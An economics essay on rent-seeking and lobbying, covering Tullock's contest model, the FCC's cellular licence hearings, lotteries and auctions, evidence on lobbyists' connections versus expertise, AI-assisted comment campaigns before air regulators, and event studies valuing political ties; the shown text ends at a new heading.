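Gordon Tullock set out the model in a 1980 essay, *Efficient Rent-Seeking*. Each rival buys effort, such as pages of argument or hours of meetings, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Each unit of effort works like a raffle ticket. Suppose the gravel permit is worth $V$ = 100 thousand dollars. If one firm buys 30 tickets and the other buys 10, the first has a 75 percent chance of getting the permit.

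Now let $n$ identical firms compete, each paying $c$ per unit of effort. If a firm buys $x$ units and all the firms together buy $X$, it expects to gain

$$V\frac{x}{X} - cx$$

The firm keeps buying until the next unit adds only as much to its expected winnings as it costs, which happens when

$$V\frac{X-x}{X^2} = c$$

Identical firms choose the same effort, so $X = nx$. Putting that into the equation gives each firm's spending as $cx = V(n-1)/n^2$, and the spending of all $n$ firms together as

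$$V\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The amount each firm spends does not depend on the cost of effort, $c$. Two firms spend $25,000 each, or $50,000 in total, and ten firms spend $9,000 each, or $90,000 in total. If a page of argument costs $100, each of two firms buys 250 pages. If AI cuts the cost to $10, each buys 2,500. Their spending and their chances of winning stay the same, but the county clerk has ten times as much to read.

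Waste does rise with the number of rivals. As with Krueger's import licences, someone who holds the prize by right and has no rivals wastes nothing. The contest uses up 50 if one equal outsider can enter, and 90 if nine can.

Waste also depends on how strongly effort affects the result. If each firm's effort is raised to a power $r$ before the shares are calculated, total spending becomes $rV(n-1)/n$, as long as firms can still expect to at least break even. With two firms and $V = 100$, total spending is 25 when $r$ is 0.5 and 100 when $r$ is 2. AI could raise or lower $r$. Firms would spend less if officials stopped paying attention to polish. But if officials use AI to detect small differences in quality, a little extra effort could decide the contest, and firms would spend more.

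### When anyone can enter

Often a firm must pay something just to take part, such as the price of a drainage survey. Call this fixed cost $F$. After paying for its lobbying, each of $n$ firms expects to keep $V/n^2$, so newcomers keep arriving until that only just covers $F$, at which point $n$ is about $\sqrt{V/F}$. (Economists call this the long run, and Corcoran (1984), in *Long-run equilibrium and total expenditures in rent-seeking*, is an early study of it.)

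When the survey costs 25, two firms enter. Together they spend 50 on lobbying and 50 on surveys, which uses up the permit's full value of 100. When AI cuts the cost of a survey to 1, ten firms enter and spend 90 on lobbying and 10 on surveys, which again totals 100. The total often falls slightly short of the permit's value because the number of firms must be whole. At a survey cost of 3, for example, five firms enter and spend 95 in total.

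So cheaper entry adds little waste where anyone could already enter, but it can add a lot where something other than cost kept rivals out. If only two firms in the county had staff who could prepare an application, at a cost of 1 per application, they would use up 52 between them. If AI let eight more firms apply on the same terms, the total would rise to 100.

### When one firm has friends

Connections enter the model as weights. If a page from the commissioner's friend counts for as much as four pages from a stranger, the friend's effort has a weight of 4 and the stranger's a weight of 1. With weights $a_1$ and $a_2$, the first firm's chance of winning is

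$$p_1 = \frac{a_1x_1}{a_1x_1 + a_2x_2}$$

Let the firms pay $c_1$ and $c_2$ per unit of effort. Each again buys until the next unit only just pays for itself:

$$\frac{V a_1 a_2 x_2}{(a_1x_1+a_2x_2)^2} = c_1 \qquad \frac{V a_1 a_2 x_1}{(a_1x_1+a_2x_2)^2} = c_2$$

Dividing one equation by the other gives $c_1x_1 = c_2x_2$. Both firms spend the same amount of money, though one gets more influence for it. Putting this back into the formula for $p_1$ gives

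$$p_1 = \frac{a_1/c_1}{a_1/c_1 + a_2/c_2}$$

and total spending is $2Vp_1(1-p_1)$. If AI makes the two costs equal, they cancel, and the first firm's chance becomes $a_1/(a_1+a_2)$. Connections alone then decide the odds.

The table shows what happens when AI equalises costs in three different counties. Each advantage is four to one.

| Before AI | Firm 1's chance before | Total spending before | Firm 1's chance after | Total spending after |
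|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal connections, firm 1 lobbies more cheaply | 80% | 32 | 50% | 50 |
| Firm 1 has the connections, firm 2 lobbies more cheaply | 50% | 50 | 80% | 32 |
| Firm 1 has both advantages | 94% | 11 | 80% | 32 |

In the first county, neither firm has friends in office, but one has a large legal department. AI removes that advantage and makes the contest fair. Spending rises from 32 to 50 because both firms now have a good chance of winning, which gives them reason to spend more. In the second county, an outsider makes up for its lack of friends in office with better lawyers. Once its rival can buy the same legal work from an AI, the outsider's chance of winning falls from 50 to 20 percent, as the first view predicts. In the third county, the established firm has both friends in office and better lawyers. AI helps the outsider there, though it still loses four times out of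 five.

In this model, two firms together spend the most on lobbying when their chances of winning are equal. Bringing the odds closer therefore increases waste, unless the prize shrinks or officials change how they award it.

Lopsided contests cause a different kind of loss. Palda (1999), in *Improper Selection of High-cost Producers in the Rent-Seeking Contest*, points out that society also loses when the less efficient firm wins the licence. If the connected firm spends 10 more than its rival to dig the same gravel, and wins 80 percent of the time, the expected loss is 8. Cheap productive skill should reduce this loss, since two firms with the same AI engineers will dig at similar cost. The outsider is still treated unfairly, but the unfairness adds little to the cost of digging the county's gravel.

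### The cellular licences

American mobile-phone licences provide a good test of the model, because the government awarded similar licences by three different methods in little more than a decade. In the early 1980s the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) divided the country into 734 markets and created two free cellular licences in each, one for an existing telephone company and one for a newcomer.

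Since 1927 the government had settled rival claims to radio licences through comparative hearings, in which applicants argued over who would best serve the public interest. This gave officials wide discretion. *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase* (Hazlett, Porter and Smith, 2011) recounts how Lyndon Johnson, then a congressman, allied himself with the FCC's chairman and befriended its staff, and how his wife came to own radio and television stations at bargain prices.

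The FCC narrowed its hearings for cellular licences to a few points, chiefly how much of a market each applicant would cover, and applicants then competed on those points. Gregson's *Cellular licenses*, a history in the trade publication RCR Wireless, reports that one company sent in 240 cartons of binders and that people involved recalled licences that were decided by a single transmitter site. By some estimates a hearing cost applicants several hundred thousand dollars. The hearings for the 30 largest markets took more than two years, according to *Where Do We Go From Here?*, a 1997 study by Bazelon, Beider and Moore for the Congressional Budget Office. The telephone companies' side of the contest went more smoothly because a market typically had only one such applicant, and where there were more they usually reached a deal. Newcomers, with up to eight applicants in a market, found it harder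 to settle.

The FCC asked Congress for permission to hold auctions. Congress refused but allowed lotteries, and in May 1984 the FCC decided to use them for every market outside the top 30. Applications had already been rising, from nearly 200 for the first 30 markets to more than 350 for the next 30 and more than 550 for the 30 after that. The following 30 markets were the first in which applicants knew from the start that there would be a lottery, and they drew more than 5,100 applications. The last round of metropolitan markets, in 1986, drew more than 37,000.

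Firms known as application mills made this possible. Each citizen could enter only once per market and had to show the technical and financial ability to build a phone network. The mills prepared the engineering plans and financial papers, then copied them for thousands of customers. The winners included a plumber and a welder who didn't intend to build anything but could sell their licences to phone companies. In 1985 the FCC's chairman complained to a senator that many applicants "viewed this lottery as a sweepstakes".

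A small change to the model explains the flood of applications. In a draw with one ticket each, extra effort gains nothing, so people compete only by entering. Each of $n$ entrants expects to win $V/n$, and people keep entering until that falls to the application cost $F$, so $n = V/F$. With a prize of 100 and an application cost of 1, a hundred people enter, compared with ten in the earlier contest. If the cost falls to 0.1, a thousand enter. In both cases, total spending on applications equals the whole prize, even though no official has any favours to give. Hazlett (1998), in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*, similarly concludes that the real lotteries took politics out of the awards but left much of the waste.

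A recent theoretical paper suggests that the entry requirement made matters worse. *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (Valvassori Bolgè, 2026) finds that an organiser who regards effort as wasteful should give every candidate the same chance, however hard they work. An organiser who wants the most total effort should set a minimum standard and draw lots among those who meet it, as long as performance can be measured fairly accurately. The FCC wanted less paperwork, but its lottery had the form that encourages the most effort. Equal chances work in the paper partly because the number of candidates is fixed, which it wasn't for cellular licences. The problem may be returning in research funding. Valvassori Bolgè notes that applications for the European Research Council's Starting Grants rose 60.4 percent in a year, but does not attribute the rise to AI.

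### How much the lotteries wasted

Hazlett and Robert Michaels estimated in 1993 that applicants for the cellular lotteries used up between $500 million and $1 billion in resources. There were nearly 400,000 applications, so each used up roughly $1,250 to $2,500. According to Hazlett, the Treasury lost several times the total by giving the licences away. The waste was therefore large but well below the value of the licences, whereas in the model with free entry the two are nearly equal. Perhaps many people never heard of the lottery, or didn't want to gamble a thousand dollars on it.

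The figures fit the model better on what happens when applying becomes cheaper. At the average cost implied by the estimate, the 37,000 applications of 1986 cost between $46 million and $93 million in total. If each of the nearly 200 applications for the top 30 markets cost $300,000 (a guess within "several hundred thousand"), they cost about $60 million in total. The cost of an application had fallen by more than 99 percent, but total spending on a round of licences doesn't seem to have fallen much, if at all. The later licences were for smaller cities, so the waste probably grew relative to the value of the licences.

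The FCC's change of method may not explain the whole increase, because cellular phones proved far more popular than analysts had expected, which would have attracted more applicants under any system. But applications jumped from about 550 to 5,100 just as the method changed, and steady growth in demand is unlikely to explain a ninefold increase from one set of 30 markets to the next.

The lotteries also scattered licences among people who couldn't use them. Phone companies spent years buying up the licences to build wider networks. Hazlett and colleagues cite an estimate that brokers' fees came to $190 million in 1991 alone.

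Congress permitted auctions in 1993. The first large one for mobile-phone licences, which ended in March 1995, drew 30 applicants for 99 licences and raised about $7 billion. Applicants who only hoped to resell a free licence no longer had a reason to apply. A winning bid isn't waste in Tullock's sense, because the money goes to the Treasury and can pay for something else. The FCC spent almost $50 million on its auctions through fiscal 1996, and bidders also had to pay advisers, but Bazelon and colleagues judge that auctions probably cost everyone less than hearings or lotteries would have.

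Auctions didn't end the search for favours, though. Congress wanted small businesses to win some licences, so the FCC offered them discounts and cheap credit in one sale. The largest winner, NextWave, had backing from Qualcomm and Sony, and critics accused high bidders of acting as fronts for bigger companies. Several winners later defaulted or went bankrupt.

Economists had been recommending auctions since the 1950s. Hazlett attributes the delay partly to the influence over programmes that regulators and politicians gained by giving broadcasters free licences. The auctions Congress authorised in 1993 still excluded radio and television licences. Officials who benefit from discretion may therefore prefer a wasteful contest, and auctions can be a remedy only where those officials agree to hold them.

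### Where the model fails

In laboratory tests, the model predicts how people respond to changes in a contest better than it predicts how much they spend. In *Rent-Seeking for a Risky Rent*, Öncüler and Croson ran an experiment with American and Turkish subjects in which the winner might get nothing. The subjects responded to changes in the contest as the theory predicts but spent significantly more than it predicts. Studies of actual rent-seeking, however, suggest that the claim that rivals use up the entire prize overstates the waste. Reviewing this research in *Empirical Evidence on Rent-Seeking Costs*, del Rosal (2019) concludes that the waste is "far from complete" in the papers that address the question.

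One reason may be that groups do much of the lobbying. *The social cost of contestable benefits* argues that losses are smaller when groups seek a benefit that all their members will share. Suppose two trade associations, each with five members, compete over a rule worth 100 to whichever wins. Each member gains only 20 from a win and contributes accordingly, so the associations spend 10 in total instead of the 50 they would spend if each acted as one. Olson's free-rider problem therefore limits spending. If AI makes it easier for associations to get members to pay their share, total spending will rise toward 50.

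The model also treats the prize as fixed. A cellular licence was valuable partly because each market had only two. After the FCC auctioned more licences, new competitors entered, and Hazlett and colleagues report that phone companies' average revenue per minute fell from over 50 cents to 6.4 cents in 2007. Better technology would have brought prices down anyway, but they estimate that revenue per minute fell to at least 70 percent below its earlier trend. In Tullock's model, if extra permits cut the value of each from 100 to 40, two firms' combined spending to win one would fall from 50 to 20. Cheaper paperwork doesn't provide that saving. Lobbying can also make the prize larger, for example when existing firms persuade the county to stop issuing permits to others.

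Some lobbying effort is also useful. *Delegation and Lobbying* (Groll and O'Halloran, 2025) reviews models in which lobbies give officials expertise they lack. A gravel firm may pay for a traffic study solely to discredit its rival, but the county still learns something if the study finds that lorries would have to take a blind bend. AI makes such studies cheaper, and Tullock's model does not include that benefit. The benefit depends on officials finding the useful study, which is harder if thousands of AI-written public comments arrive with it.

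Groll and O'Halloran also present a model of their own, in which cheaper lobbying can make visible lobbying disappear. An agency wants a rule of strictness $x_A$, and the industry wants no rule at all, or zero. The industry can put pressure on the agency through testimony, lawsuits and the like. An amount of pressure $e$ costs the industry $\alpha e^2$ and costs the agency $\beta e$. Because the agency anticipates the pressure, the final strictness of the rule is

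$$x = x_A - \frac{\beta}{2\alpha}$$

as long as this is above zero. Let $x_A$ be 10 and $\beta$ be 4. When $\alpha$ is 1, the rule ends up at 8. If lobbying becomes cheaper and $\alpha$ falls to 0.25, the rule ends up at 2. At 0.2 it reaches zero, because the agency proposes what the industry wants in order to avoid the fight, and the industry doesn't need to lobby. Spending on lobbying has then fallen to nothing while the industry gets everything it wanted, so a drop in reported lobbying after AI arrives wouldn't be evidence that firms had lost influence.

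## Can AI replace the lobbyist's connections?

Lobbyists sell arguments and connections as a package, but the contest model treats them as separate, so in the model AI can make arguments cheaper without affecting connections. A gravel firm that hires the commissioner's former aide gets someone who can explain drainage law, who knows which objections worry the commissioner, and whose calls the commissioner returns. AI can explain the law, and it might work out some of the commissioner's worries from old speeches and votes, but it can't get the commissioner to return a call. How much of the old fee the aide can still charge depends on which of these services clients were paying for.

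### Expertise or access?

American lobbyists file reports that list the client, the issues, the fee and everyone who worked on the case. *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) uses the federal reports from 1999 to 2008, which cover about 37,000 lobbyists. The reports don't show how much lobbyists know or which politicians are their friends, so the paper uses a proxy for each.

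They measured expertise by how narrowly a lobbyist worked. Each report includes one or more issues from a list of 76, and they divided its fee equally among the lobbyists and issues named. A lobbyist counted as a specialist if the same issue made up at least a quarter of the lobbyist's work, by value, in every active year. About one in four qualified. This measures focus rather than knowledge, since someone can work on farm policy for ten years without learning much about farming.

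They measured connections by the lobbyists' own campaign donations. The median donation was $500, which is too little to buy much, so they read it as a sign that the lobbyist and the politician already knew each other. The sign is noisy, though. Of 127 lobbyists with a relative in Congress, only 38.6 percent had donated to that relative, and donations picked up only about 40 percent of the pairs in which the lobbyist had once worked for the politician. Because the measure misses so many real ties, it probably understates their value.

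The best test uses politicians who change committees. When a member of Congress moves from health to defence, a lobbyist who sells knowledge of health policy should stay with health, while one who sells access to that member should start lobbying on defence. Across all possible pairs of a lobbyist and a switching politician, the two took up an average of 0.16 new issues in common. If the lobbyist had previously donated to the politician, the overlap was 17 to 77 percent higher, depending on the controls used. Only lobbyists of the politician's own party followed the politician to new issues, and non-specialists did so more than specialists.

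Expertise still mattered somewhat. About 17 percent of the non-specialists connected to a politician belonged to the opposite party, and the share was 9 percentage points higher among specialists. Theories of lobbying as information predict this difference, because a politician learns more from two experts with opposite biases than from two who agree. But specialists from the other party made up only 7.6 percent of a typical politician's connected lobbyists, while non-specialists from the same party made up 59.1 percent.

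Bertrand and colleagues estimated the price of each quality by comparing the fees on about 191,000 reports from outside lobbying firms, adjusting for the issues, the year and the size of the team. This comparison can't separate one lobbyist's value from that of a colleague on the same report, so they also followed long-serving lobbyists as their teams changed and estimated how much each one added to the fee.

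| | Specialists | Connected lobbyists |
|---|---|---|
| Fee for a report with at least one on the team | 3–5% higher | 8–10% higher |
| What the lobbyist's own name adds | No premium | 6–10% for those with five or more connections |
| When demand rises | No gain when spending on their issue grows | Republicans earned up to 30% more than Democrats under a Republican government |

A relevant connection added between $5,056 and $6,320 to an average report of $63,200. Lobbyists worked on at least 23 reports a year on average, so a connection relevant to all of them would bring in more than $116,000 a year.

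The larger premium for connections doesn't prove that they do more than expertise to win a case, because prices also depend on scarcity. When spending on an issue jumped, non-specialists began working on it, and clients could also get experts from industry or universities. Expertise was fairly easy to find in Washington long before AI, so AI has only a small premium for it left to remove. The first view assumes that skill is plentiful and access is scarce, which seems to have been true of lobbying twenty years ago.

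Another result fits the first view less well. In that view's formula, if skill is a poor substitute for access, expertise should raise a connected lobbyist's fee by a larger percentage than an unconnected lobbyist's. Bertrand and colleagues looked for such an effect and found no sizable one, though their rough measures could have hidden it. If the result is accurate, it suggests an elasticity of substitution of about one, at which access keeps the same share of income however cheap skill becomes.

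### When the senator leaves

Much of this income comes from the "revolving door", the movement of people between government and the firms or lobbies that deal with it. Lobbyists who used to be congressional staff bring in about twice as much revenue as those who never worked in government, according to an article from the Social Market Foundation. The comparison alone doesn't show that connections explain the gap, since Congress may hire able people who would do well anywhere.

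Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, got round this problem by studying what happened to lobbyists' revenue when a senator they had once worked for left office. The lobbyist loses a connection but still knows as much about tax law as before. Revenue fell by 24 percent. The fall was immediate and lasting, and it was larger if the senator had been powerful. A 2010 column by Blanes i Vidal and colleagues, based on an early version of the results, put the fall at 20 percent, or $177,000 a year. A draft of *Revolving Door Lobbyists* found a similar loss for lobbyists tied to members of the House of Representatives, but only if the member was senior or well placed.

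When a senator leaves office, the lobbyist loses a friendship and the use of what they knew about how that senator thinks, such as which arguments worked and which adviser to see first. The study can't separate these two losses. AI might reproduce part of that knowledge from the public record, so the 24 percent is probably an upper limit on what trust in that one relationship was worth. But the lobbyist still has other friends in Congress, and some of the remaining 76 percent must come from them.

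Lobbyists also move the other way, into government. Egerod and McCrain (2018), in *Lobbyists as Government Employees*, matched President Trump's first 1,066 agency appointees to lobbying records and found 35 lobbying firms that had lost at least one employee to the new administration by mid-2017. These firms lost the person's skill but gained a contact in government. Their revenue rose by 21 percent compared with other lobbying firms, when it should have fallen if clients paid mainly for skill. Comparing firms whose employees left in the first quarter of 2017 with those whose employees left in the second gives an increase of 65 percent.

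The gap between 21 and 65 percent is a reason for caution, and the paper is also a preliminary draft covering only the first months of one presidency. The gains seem to have been largest at firms whose staff had donated to Democrats and so had few friends in the new government, though only one of the two methods shows this clearly. Egerod and McCrain offer a fairly innocent explanation. After a surprise election, clients badly wanted to know what the administration would do, and a former colleague inside it could help a firm find out.

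All three studies predate AI tools that can draft a brief or summarise a bill. They also measure what clients pay, which may differ from what lobbyists achieve, and they cover only registered lobbyists. D'Este estimates that unregistered lobbyists contributed $149 million in revenue, mostly at the largest and busiest firms, so the official records probably miss some of the best-connected people.

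The obvious next step would be to repeat the senator study with data from the AI years. If lobbyists' revenue fell by a larger percentage after a senator left than it did in the original study, that would show that connections had become a larger part of what lobbyists sell, but not that anyone was paying more for them. Suppose a lobbyist earns $500,000 a year, of which $120,000 depends on one senator. When the senator retires, revenue falls by 24 percent. If AI had already taken over research and drafting that used to earn the lobbyist $200,000, the retirement would instead cut revenue from $300,000 to $180,000, a fall of 40 percent, even though the connection was still worth $120,000.

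### Twenty thousand comments

Pay data can't show whether large numbers of cheap messages can replace a well-connected lobbyist. In the most often cited case, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in Southern California, voted 7 to 5 on June 6, 2025, to reject two rules on home heating. The rules would have put a fee on new gas furnaces and water heaters and set rising sales targets for electric ones. The agency expected them to prevent about 2,500 early deaths.

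Before the vote, the board received more than 20,000 comments against the rules, on a type of agenda item that usually draws a handful. The comments came through CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that public records and agency staff confirm both the number and the source. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, has taken credit for the campaign. The result of the vote is also well established.

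It is much less clear who wrote the comments. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that agency staff contacted 172 of the people named as senders. Only five replied. Two said they had sent a letter and three knew nothing about one. The share of false comments in this sample could therefore be anywhere from under 2 percent, if everyone who stayed silent was a genuine sender, to about 99 percent, if none of them was. The check proves that some people's names were used without their knowledge, but it gives almost no indication of how many.

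Other details look bad for the campaign. One email thanked the agency's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own staff had written. Several messages came from a single CiviClick address but carried different people's names. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, says the company contacted more than half a million people in the region. If that is right, about one in 25 of them sent a message, and real residents could have sent that many.

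It is also uncertain whether AI wrote any of the emails. Clevinger denies that the company used AI in this campaign but confirms that it sells AI tools for personalising messages. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, from June 2026, reports that the agency had examined language patterns and metadata and found the emails suspect, but had not definitively concluded that AI generated them. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* calls the comments AI-generated in its headline. The Sierra Club supported the rules and sent the letter in which 22 state and local officials asked for an investigation. No formal investigation had begun when Takemura reported on the case in March 2026.

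The claim that the comments changed the vote is an inference. Unnamed agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the comments almost certainly influenced the board, while the agency's spokeswoman wouldn't comment. Klink said in a sponsored article that CiviClick had "made the ultimate difference", but he and the company both gain customers if people believe that. Their opponents also have a reason to agree, because they have a better case for reopening the rules if fake comments decided the vote.

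The board also faced other pressures. A federal prosecutor, the Trump appointee Bill Essayli, had warned its members that he would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court. By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. About 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about the cost. The margin was only two votes, so the emails or any of these other pressures could have affected the outcome.

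The campaign came from insiders. Klink is a partner at California Strategies, one of the state's largest lobbying firms, whose clients include the parent company of the Southern California Gas Company. He didn't say who paid for the CiviClick campaign. Takemura reports that the gas company and its allies had also been encouraging mayors to write to the board, testify and pass resolutions against the rules. Mayors are the kind of people a regional board listens to. Cheap messages may have added to the influence of people who already had connections, rather than replacing it.

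A similar case in the San Francisco Bay Area involves another established group, a business association called the Bay Area Council. Green (2026) reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that at least 85 letters to air regulators there came from a software company that uses AI, not from the residents whose names they bore. The Council had paid the company. The regulator's staff noted what looked like local opposition and recommended delaying a rule on gas water heaters by a year, though they may have had other reasons. Chevron, a member of the Council, gave it about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026, and the Council didn't answer Green's questions about what the money was for.

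### Open doors or closed ones

AI could plausibly make connections somewhat less valuable by letting outsiders do what only professional lobbyists could do before. It could also make connections more valuable, because officials who can no longer trust the messages they receive may turn to people they know.

AI can help outsiders take part in decisions on which they used to stay silent. Planning Magazine describes a British service that lets residents who could never have hired a planning consultant register an objection to housing development, then sends their comments to projects under review. AI can also help a newcomer win supporters. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) finds that messages from leading AI models changed people's political views more than actual campaign advertisements did, whereas an earlier experiment in a similar setting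 had found no significant difference. These messages were aimed at the public, and a permit officer with a file of technical evidence may be harder to persuade. Still, officials who answer to voters care what voters think, so a newcomer to the gravel business who convinces a thousand neighbours can bring the commissioner public support as well as a well-written application.

Outsiders can also take some hope from Bertrand and colleagues' finding about opposite-party specialists. Politicians gave access to people from the other side who seemed to know their subject. But those specialists were people with careers to lose if they misled anyone. An AI-written brief may contain the same facts without giving the politician that assurance.

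The second prediction is strongest here. In a 2006 speech that Bertrand and colleagues quote, John Boehner, later Speaker of the House, said that many of the lobbyists who came to members' offices were complete mysteries to them. Without long-standing personal relationships, he said, members had no way to tell the honest ones from the rest. Polished AI paperwork makes that even harder, as the first view predicts.

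Two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline, sent through CiviClick, and found that the constituents had no idea what the commissioners were talking about. After that, a commissioner may well prefer to phone a few acquaintances next time.

Suppose a permit officer has time to read 50 letters from strangers. Before AI, 100 arrive, and 20 of them contain something the officer needs to know, so reading 50 at random turns up about 10 useful ones. Three in ten letters from the officer's acquaintances are useful, only a little better than the strangers' two in ten. After AI, strangers send 2,000 letters, and 40 are useful, twice as many as before, because AI has helped some newcomers make a good point. But 50 letters picked at random now include only about one useful one, so the officer does far better by listening to acquaintances.

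Suppose the officer now has an AI system that sorts the letters. It catches 32 of the 40 useful ones and wrongly passes 5 percent of the others, or 98. About a quarter of the letters it passes are useful, so the officer finds about 12 useful ones by reading 50. The strangers are then slightly better off than they were before AI. So whether the flood of letters helps friends or strangers depends more on whether officials have good tools for reading messages, and want to use them, than on how many messages AI can write.

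Officials may not want to use AI to find a newcomer's good point, and the same software can help them dismiss it. A post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, points out that an agency could tell an AI system to rebut and reject every critical comment, when a fair instruction would be to respond to each one. The post adds that writing a defence by hand sometimes changes an official's mind, and that an agency may lose that chance if it leaves even the first draft to AI.

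Sorting also can't recover what letters used to show about how much their senders cared. The California state senator Christopher Cabaldon, a former mayor, argues that public comment works partly because it takes effort, which shows officials how much people care. If a hundred residents each gave up an evening to write about the gravel pit, the commissioner learned that a hundred people minded a great deal. A hundred letters that took ten seconds each don't show that, even if every sender is real and every argument is sound. Identity checks, one remedy agencies are considering, would show that the senders exist but not how strongly they feel.

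On present evidence, outsiders have the best chance when the official must give reasons and the decision depends on facts that someone can check, such as whether a drainage plan meets the standard. Friends of the official have the advantage when the official has to judge whether a promise is sincere or how angry voters are. Ordinary residents may have the most to lose, because they had no lobbyist or friend on the commission but could once make up for it by writing in large numbers.

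## How much a political connection is worth, and where

Lobbyists' fees are only a rough guide to what a connection earns their clients, who may overpay. Economists have therefore measured how a firm's share price, contracts or tariff bill changes when it has a friend in office. Their estimates range from roughly a quarter of a firm's value in Indonesia in the 1990s to nothing for firms close to an American vice-president. One study of elections to Congress found that firms did worse when a director's old classmate won.

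### Rumours about a president

Many of these estimates come from event studies, which measure how a firm's share price changes around the date of some news. Economists subtract the change they would expect given how the rest of the market moved, and attribute the remainder, called the abnormal return, to the news. Suppose a gravel company's shares normally move in line with the market. If they rise 4 percent on the day the owner's brother becomes governor, while the market rises 1 percent, the abnormal return is 3 percent.

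The best-known study is Raymond Fisman's *Estimating the Value of Political Connections* (2001). President Suharto had ruled Indonesia since the 1960s, and his children and friends owned large companies. A consulting firm in Jakarta had scored business groups from 1 to 5 by their closeness to him. Fisman tracked the share prices of 79 listed firms through six bouts of rumours that Suharto was ill, between 1995 and 1997. Firms with higher scores lost more of their market value, and the gap was wider when the rumours made the whole market fall further. Investment bankers had told Fisman that the market would fall about 20 percent if Suharto died suddenly. In a fall of that size, he estimated, the best-connected firms would have lost about 23 percentage points more than the least connected. The evidence that connected firms fell further is good, but the 23-point estimate depends on the bankers'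 guess.

Mara Faccio's *Politically Connected Firms* (2006) covers more than 20,000 listed companies in 47 countries. It counts a company as connected if a large shareholder or top officer held national political office or was close to someone who did, and 541 met that definition. News of a new connection raised a company's share price by about 1.4 percent on average. Reviewing this research in *Politics and Finance*, Akey, Gupta and Lewellen (2025) note that such ties are much more common in countries that people regard as corrupt or that place few limits on politicians' conflicts of interest.

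One reason the average is so much smaller than Fisman's figure may be that investors often see the news coming. Suppose a friend in office would add $V$ to a firm's value, and investors think the friend has a chance $p$ of winning an election. The share price already includes $pV$. A win then adds only $(1-p)V$, and a defeat takes away $pV$. If $V$ is $10 million and the friend is an 80 percent favourite, the win adds just $2 million. However, the gap between winning and losing is

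$$(1-p)V + pV = V$$

whatever the odds were. Several later studies therefore compare firms whose friends narrowly won with firms whose friends narrowly lost. This is a regression discontinuity, a comparison of cases just above and just below a cut-off, and it has the further advantage that luck largely decides very close elections.

### Geithner and Cheney

Studies of political connections in the United States have found both large effects and none. In November 2008, during the financial crisis, news came out that Timothy Geithner would be the next Treasury Secretary. Geithner ran the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and knew many of the city's bankers. *The Value of Connections in Turbulent Times* (Acemoglu and colleagues, 2016) found that financial firms with prior ties to him had abnormal returns of about 6 percent after the first full day of trading and about 12 percent after ten days.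 When his unpaid taxes later threatened his nomination, the same firms lost value.

The reversal is useful evidence, because a general recovery in bank shares wouldn't have reversed on news about Geithner's taxes. But his contacts ran the kind of large, troubled banks that had most to gain from any Treasury Secretary who favoured rescues, so part of the rise may have reflected investors' expectations about his policies. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that in a crisis, with little time and wide discretion, officials rely on the advice of people they already know. They don't claim that Geithner intended to do anyone a favour.

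Fisman and several co-authors looked for a similar effect among firms tied to Vice-President Dick Cheney, who had run the oil-services company Halliburton before taking office. The firms' share prices didn't respond to news about Cheney's health and political future, to the odds of a Bush victory or to the odds of war in Iraq. Fisman's team took this as a sign of strong American institutions. It could also mean that investors expected the firms to keep their government work whoever was vice-president.

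A vice-president has little formal power to award contracts, while the Treasury in late 2008 was deciding which banks to save, sometimes over a weekend. American officials can matter a great deal to particular firms in calmer times too. When Henry Jackson, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence committee, died suddenly in 1983, defence contractors in his home state of Washington lost value, and those in Georgia gained because the next Democrat in line came from there.

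### A classmate in Congress

*Power, Scrutiny, and Congressmen's Favoritism for Friends' Firms* (Do, Lee and colleagues, 2023) matched candidates for Congress with company directors who had attended the same university within a year of them. These ties were decades old, so no firm had formed one to profit from the election. The study then compared the share prices of firms connected to narrow winners with those of firms connected to narrow losers.

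After a week, firms tied to winners had lost 1.3 percent and firms tied to losers had gained 1.9 percent, a gap of 3.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of 1.6 points either way. The formula above predicts this fairly even split for a race that investors saw as a toss-up. For the median firm in the sample, worth $656 million, the gap comes to about $21 million.

Shareholders reacted well to a director's friend losing mainly when the friend was a challenger who already held a position in state politics and stayed there after the loss. Do and colleagues argue that state politicians have considerable power and little oversight, while members of Congress have more power but face much more scrutiny from the press and opponents. Politicians early in their careers have the most to lose from a scandal, so they become more careful about helping friends. As this explanation predicts, the effect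 was weaker for politicians later in their careers.

Another possible explanation is that a member of Congress has less to offer. A state official may be able to hurry a permit along, whereas a new congressman has one vote among 435. To test whether scrutiny matters, Do and colleagues used the spread of Craigslist, a classified advertising website that took income from local newspapers. With fewer reporters watching state politicians, a friend in state politics should become more useful, and losing that friend to Washington should hurt more. They found that the loss did hurt more after Craigslist arrived. The effect was also stronger in states whose capitals are far from the main cities, a distance that earlier research had linked to weaker oversight.

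The result doesn't hold for every firm or office. The loss disappeared for companies worth around $6.4 billion and turned into a gain for the largest, perhaps because they have more business with the federal government. In a companion study, the same team found that a candidate's narrow win in a governor's race added as much as 4.1 percent to the value of classmates' firms. Governors have a lot of power in their states, where scrutiny is weaker.

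A 2015 study by Pat Akey found that firms gained when candidates they had donated to won close congressional races. A later, more thorough study by Fowler and colleagues put the average effect very close to zero, according to Do and colleagues. American law limits how much a firm's political committee can give to a candidate, so a donation may often be too small to buy much. It may also be a poor sign of a close relationship, particularly when firms give to both sides.

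### Contracts in Brazilian towns

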